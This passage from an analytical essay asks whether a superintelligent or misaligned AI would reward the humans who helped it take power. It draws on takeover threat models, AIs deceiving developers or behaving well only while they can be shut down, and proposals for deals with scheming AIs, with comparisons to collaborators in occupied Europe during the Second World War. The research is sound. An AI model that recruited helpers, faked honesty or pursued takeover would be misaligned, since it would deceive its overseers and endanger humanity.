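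Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. People often keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The usual explanation is that a good reputation helped our ancestors so much that they evolved a general dislike of cheating, which was easier to evolve than the ability to tell when cheating was safe. Developers train an AI differently, by adjusting its internal numbers step by step to improve its performance, and Yudkowsky and Soares are very sceptical that this would produce the same dislike. Even if developers deliberately trained the AI to keep promises, it might learn a distorted version of promise-keeping that did not help people.

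They add that human honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as with the treaties Europeans made with Native Americans, though they acknowledge that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. Honour also failed at Toulon in 1942, when Hitler sent troops to seize the French fleet he had agreed to leave alone, so it was weak protection for people who relied on him. But Toulon is not evidence about what an AI would value, and an AI could have less honour than Hitler or much more.

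An AI without honour might still keep its promises while it expected to need more help, as Germany did with Henneicke's bounty hunters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this reason to disappear once the AI is superintelligent, because nobody could punish it. People seldom know that they are dealing with someone for the last time, but they can know it in the most extreme form of the commitment problem, when one side has become too strong for the other to retaliate.

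A sincere AI would also be hard to trust, because people could not tell it apart from one that was lying or mistaken about its own future conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. A buyer who cannot tell whether the car works needs at least an 80 per cent chance that it does. But sellers who notice that he cannot tell will offer him the broken cars, so he cannot rely on the proportion of all used cars that work. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter piece on the same website, adds that if people treat honest and dishonest AIs alike, an AI with inhumane goals has no incentive to be honest.

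Two superintelligent AIs might solve this problem by examining each other's workings. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. People cannot inspect an AI's future decisions this way. The AI could give them tools for checking its honesty, but they would then have to trust the tools.

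Ukrainian nationalists faced a cruder version of this difficulty in July 1941, when German officers in Galicia had orders not to give them any opinion about a Ukrainian state. The nationalists had other evidence, though, because Hitler had already let Hungary take Carpatho-Ukraine. A new AI might have no such history, or only a record of behaving perfectly while people could still switch it off.

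The AI that makes a promise may also differ from the one that must keep it. According to If Anyone Builds It, a weaker AI might be sincere, but its more capable later version might feel no more bound than an adult does by a promise made at age four. Terboven's timetable for Quisling had a similar weakness, because only Hitler could grant the peace treaty. Quisling could at least ask Hitler, though, while someone helping a young AI cannot consult a later version that does not yet exist.

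### When power shifts quickly

These arguments mostly concern an AI that people can no longer resist. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model of war to examine an earlier stage, when AI systems have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

Goldstein expects commitment problems between AIs and humans to be especially severe because their relative power could change quickly. AI systems become more capable, sometimes suddenly, as developers give them more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. If both sides expect the AI to be much stronger next year, they can also expect it to want different terms, so neither can rely on this year's agreement.

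Something similar happened to Slovakia in 1940. After defeating France, Germany no longer needed Slovakia as a showcase and began choosing Tiso's ministers, although the treaty had not changed. The Slovaks could at least see that Germany had won in France. Goldstein stresses how hard it is to measure what an AI can do, so an AI's helpers might not notice that their position had weakened until it began to treat them differently.

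He also argues that enemies find it easier to agree on limits to war when both can see that they are alike, for example in having cities, civilians and prisoners to protect. An AI might have none of these. France gave up one such similarity in 1940 when it agreed to release its German prisoners. After that, Germany's wish for Vichy's cooperation was an important protection for French prisoners. An AI would have a comparable reason for restraint only while it wanted something from people.

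Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Both measures would have to be in place before any AI became dominant. He excludes systems far stronger than humans from his analysis, because they would lose so little in a conflict that bargaining would no longer matter.

### The case that it might pay

In online discussions of AI risk, some people argue that AIs could be better than humans at rewarding those who helped them. The argument was originally about whether an early AI would choose to help humans or more advanced AIs. The reasoning is that humans coordinate badly, often break promises and have little control over what their successors will do, while advanced AIs might have none of these failings. In one version, a person living under alien oppressors who are building an AI might sensibly side with the AI in the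 hope of a reward.

The Flemish Legion gives this argument some support, since De Clercq's contract failed partly because the SS was badly coordinated. A well-coordinated AI would be less likely to break a promise by accident. But Hitler himself both gave and broke the guarantee at Toulon, so better coordination would make an AI more able to keep its promises without making it more willing. Critics add that an AI planning to cheat could honour every small promise while people still had power over it, so a good record would prove little.

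*Honorable AI*, an online essay, argues that an AI could be trustworthy even in extreme situations. Suppose the AI never lies and can bind itself to a future action. If people offer to free it in return for a promise, it can only answer with a truthful yes or no. If it prefers the deal to staying confined, it will bind itself, say yes and later keep its promise. The essay's example is an AI that agrees to block all other attempts at advanced AI for a thousand years and then leave humanity half the universe.

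The essay's author believes that some humans would keep such a promise even to aliens, and that an AI is far more likely to develop this kind of honour than a full set of human values. But the author accepts that dishonest AIs would also say they would keep their promises, and guesses that learning to make an honourable one might take a century of work. The plan also depends on people choosing the AI for its honesty, whereas an AI that secretly recruits helpers has already shown that it is willing to deceive its developers.

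Helpers may also mistake a patron's self-interest for loyalty. Eggert Reeder defended the VNV against the SS only because the party was useful to him, as he later told Himmler. The VNV's leaders could not have learned this from his conduct while their interests matched his. His case suggests that years of good treatment are poor evidence of honour, though it does not help to estimate how common honourable AIs would be.

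### Whether a cheap reward is a likely one

A dominant AI might also keep its promises because doing so would take only a small share of its resources. If it had promised a billionth of its resources to each of a million helpers, it would owe them a thousandth in total. Shulman made a short version of this argument in Patel's interview, suggesting that an AI could tell potential helpers that giving them a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly".

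The fuller version of the argument is about humans repaying AIs. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that people promise large rewards to misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human goals, if they cooperate with humans instead of helping other AIs seize power. People would pay most of the reward after the danger had passed, when they would be so rich that even a generous payment would cost them very little. The paper's other reasons to expect payment are that it would be morally right, that many of those who made the promises would still be alive, and that most people have little use for more resources once they have a vast amount.

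According to the proposal, only one of these reasons applies equally to advanced AIs repaying earlier AIs that had helped them: repayment would take little of their resources. The advanced AIs might not care about keeping promises or compensating anyone for work. They might also value every additional unit of resources as much as the last, and so never have enough. These doubts also apply to an AI repaying people. Negotiating with human helpers beforehand would give an AI a reason to make promises but no reason to keep them afterwards.

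As in the German case, rewarding helpers would therefore take few of a dominant AI's resources, but that alone gives it no reason to reward them. If the AI cares even slightly about keeping its word, it might do so when the promised reward is small enough. If it doesn't care at all, it would not choose to give even a billionth of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would not give up even small amounts of resources to keep a promise. They also predict that it would kill humanity whatever deals it had made, so its helpers would lose their lives as well as their reward.

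Germany usually paid its bounty hunters, but it also wanted more arrests, so those payments don't show whether it would have paid them just because doing so was cheap. The Dutch families on the Lüneburg Heath are a slightly better test, because many of them had little left to offer. Germany sent them home when it wanted the camps for its own people. But it was desperately short of housing by then, and a dominant AI might not face any shortages. Germany lost the war, so nobody knows how it would have treated its old helpers once it was rich and safe.

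Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, another proposal for human promises to AIs, relies on safeguards as well as on the low cost of keeping the promises. It suggests that a company donate money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so that the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Humans could also build a good record by making some payments immediately. Someone dealing with an AI could ask for similar safeguards. But a foundation is useful only while courts and banks still work, and an AI that had taken over could seize the money. Its helpers would then have nowhere else to turn, much as Pavelić lost his only alternative to German protection when Italy surrendered in 1943.

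Redwood Research adds that people can raise an offer to make up for doubts about payment, but that a very high offer may be harder to believe. This is even more true of offers from an AI, which could promise anything from a salary to a planet if it did not intend to pay.

In a footnote, Redwood Research compares an early AI that sides with a later, more powerful AI against humans to someone who betrays a besieged city, hoping that the conquerors will reward him. It calls the analogy potentially dubious and says that such traitors have had mixed results. It also notes that a city's defenders may be unable to pay off everyone who could betray them, while humans would need to pay only one or a few AIs. An AI recruiting human helpers would be in the conqueror's position. With vast resources, it could reward them all, but each would have less bargaining power because the AI could choose among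 many. Himmler could refuse Elias partly because Van de Wiele was asking for annexation without conditions. An AI with millions of potential helpers could usually find someone who asked for less, unless it needed someone who alone controlled something important. That person would lose the advantage after handing it over.
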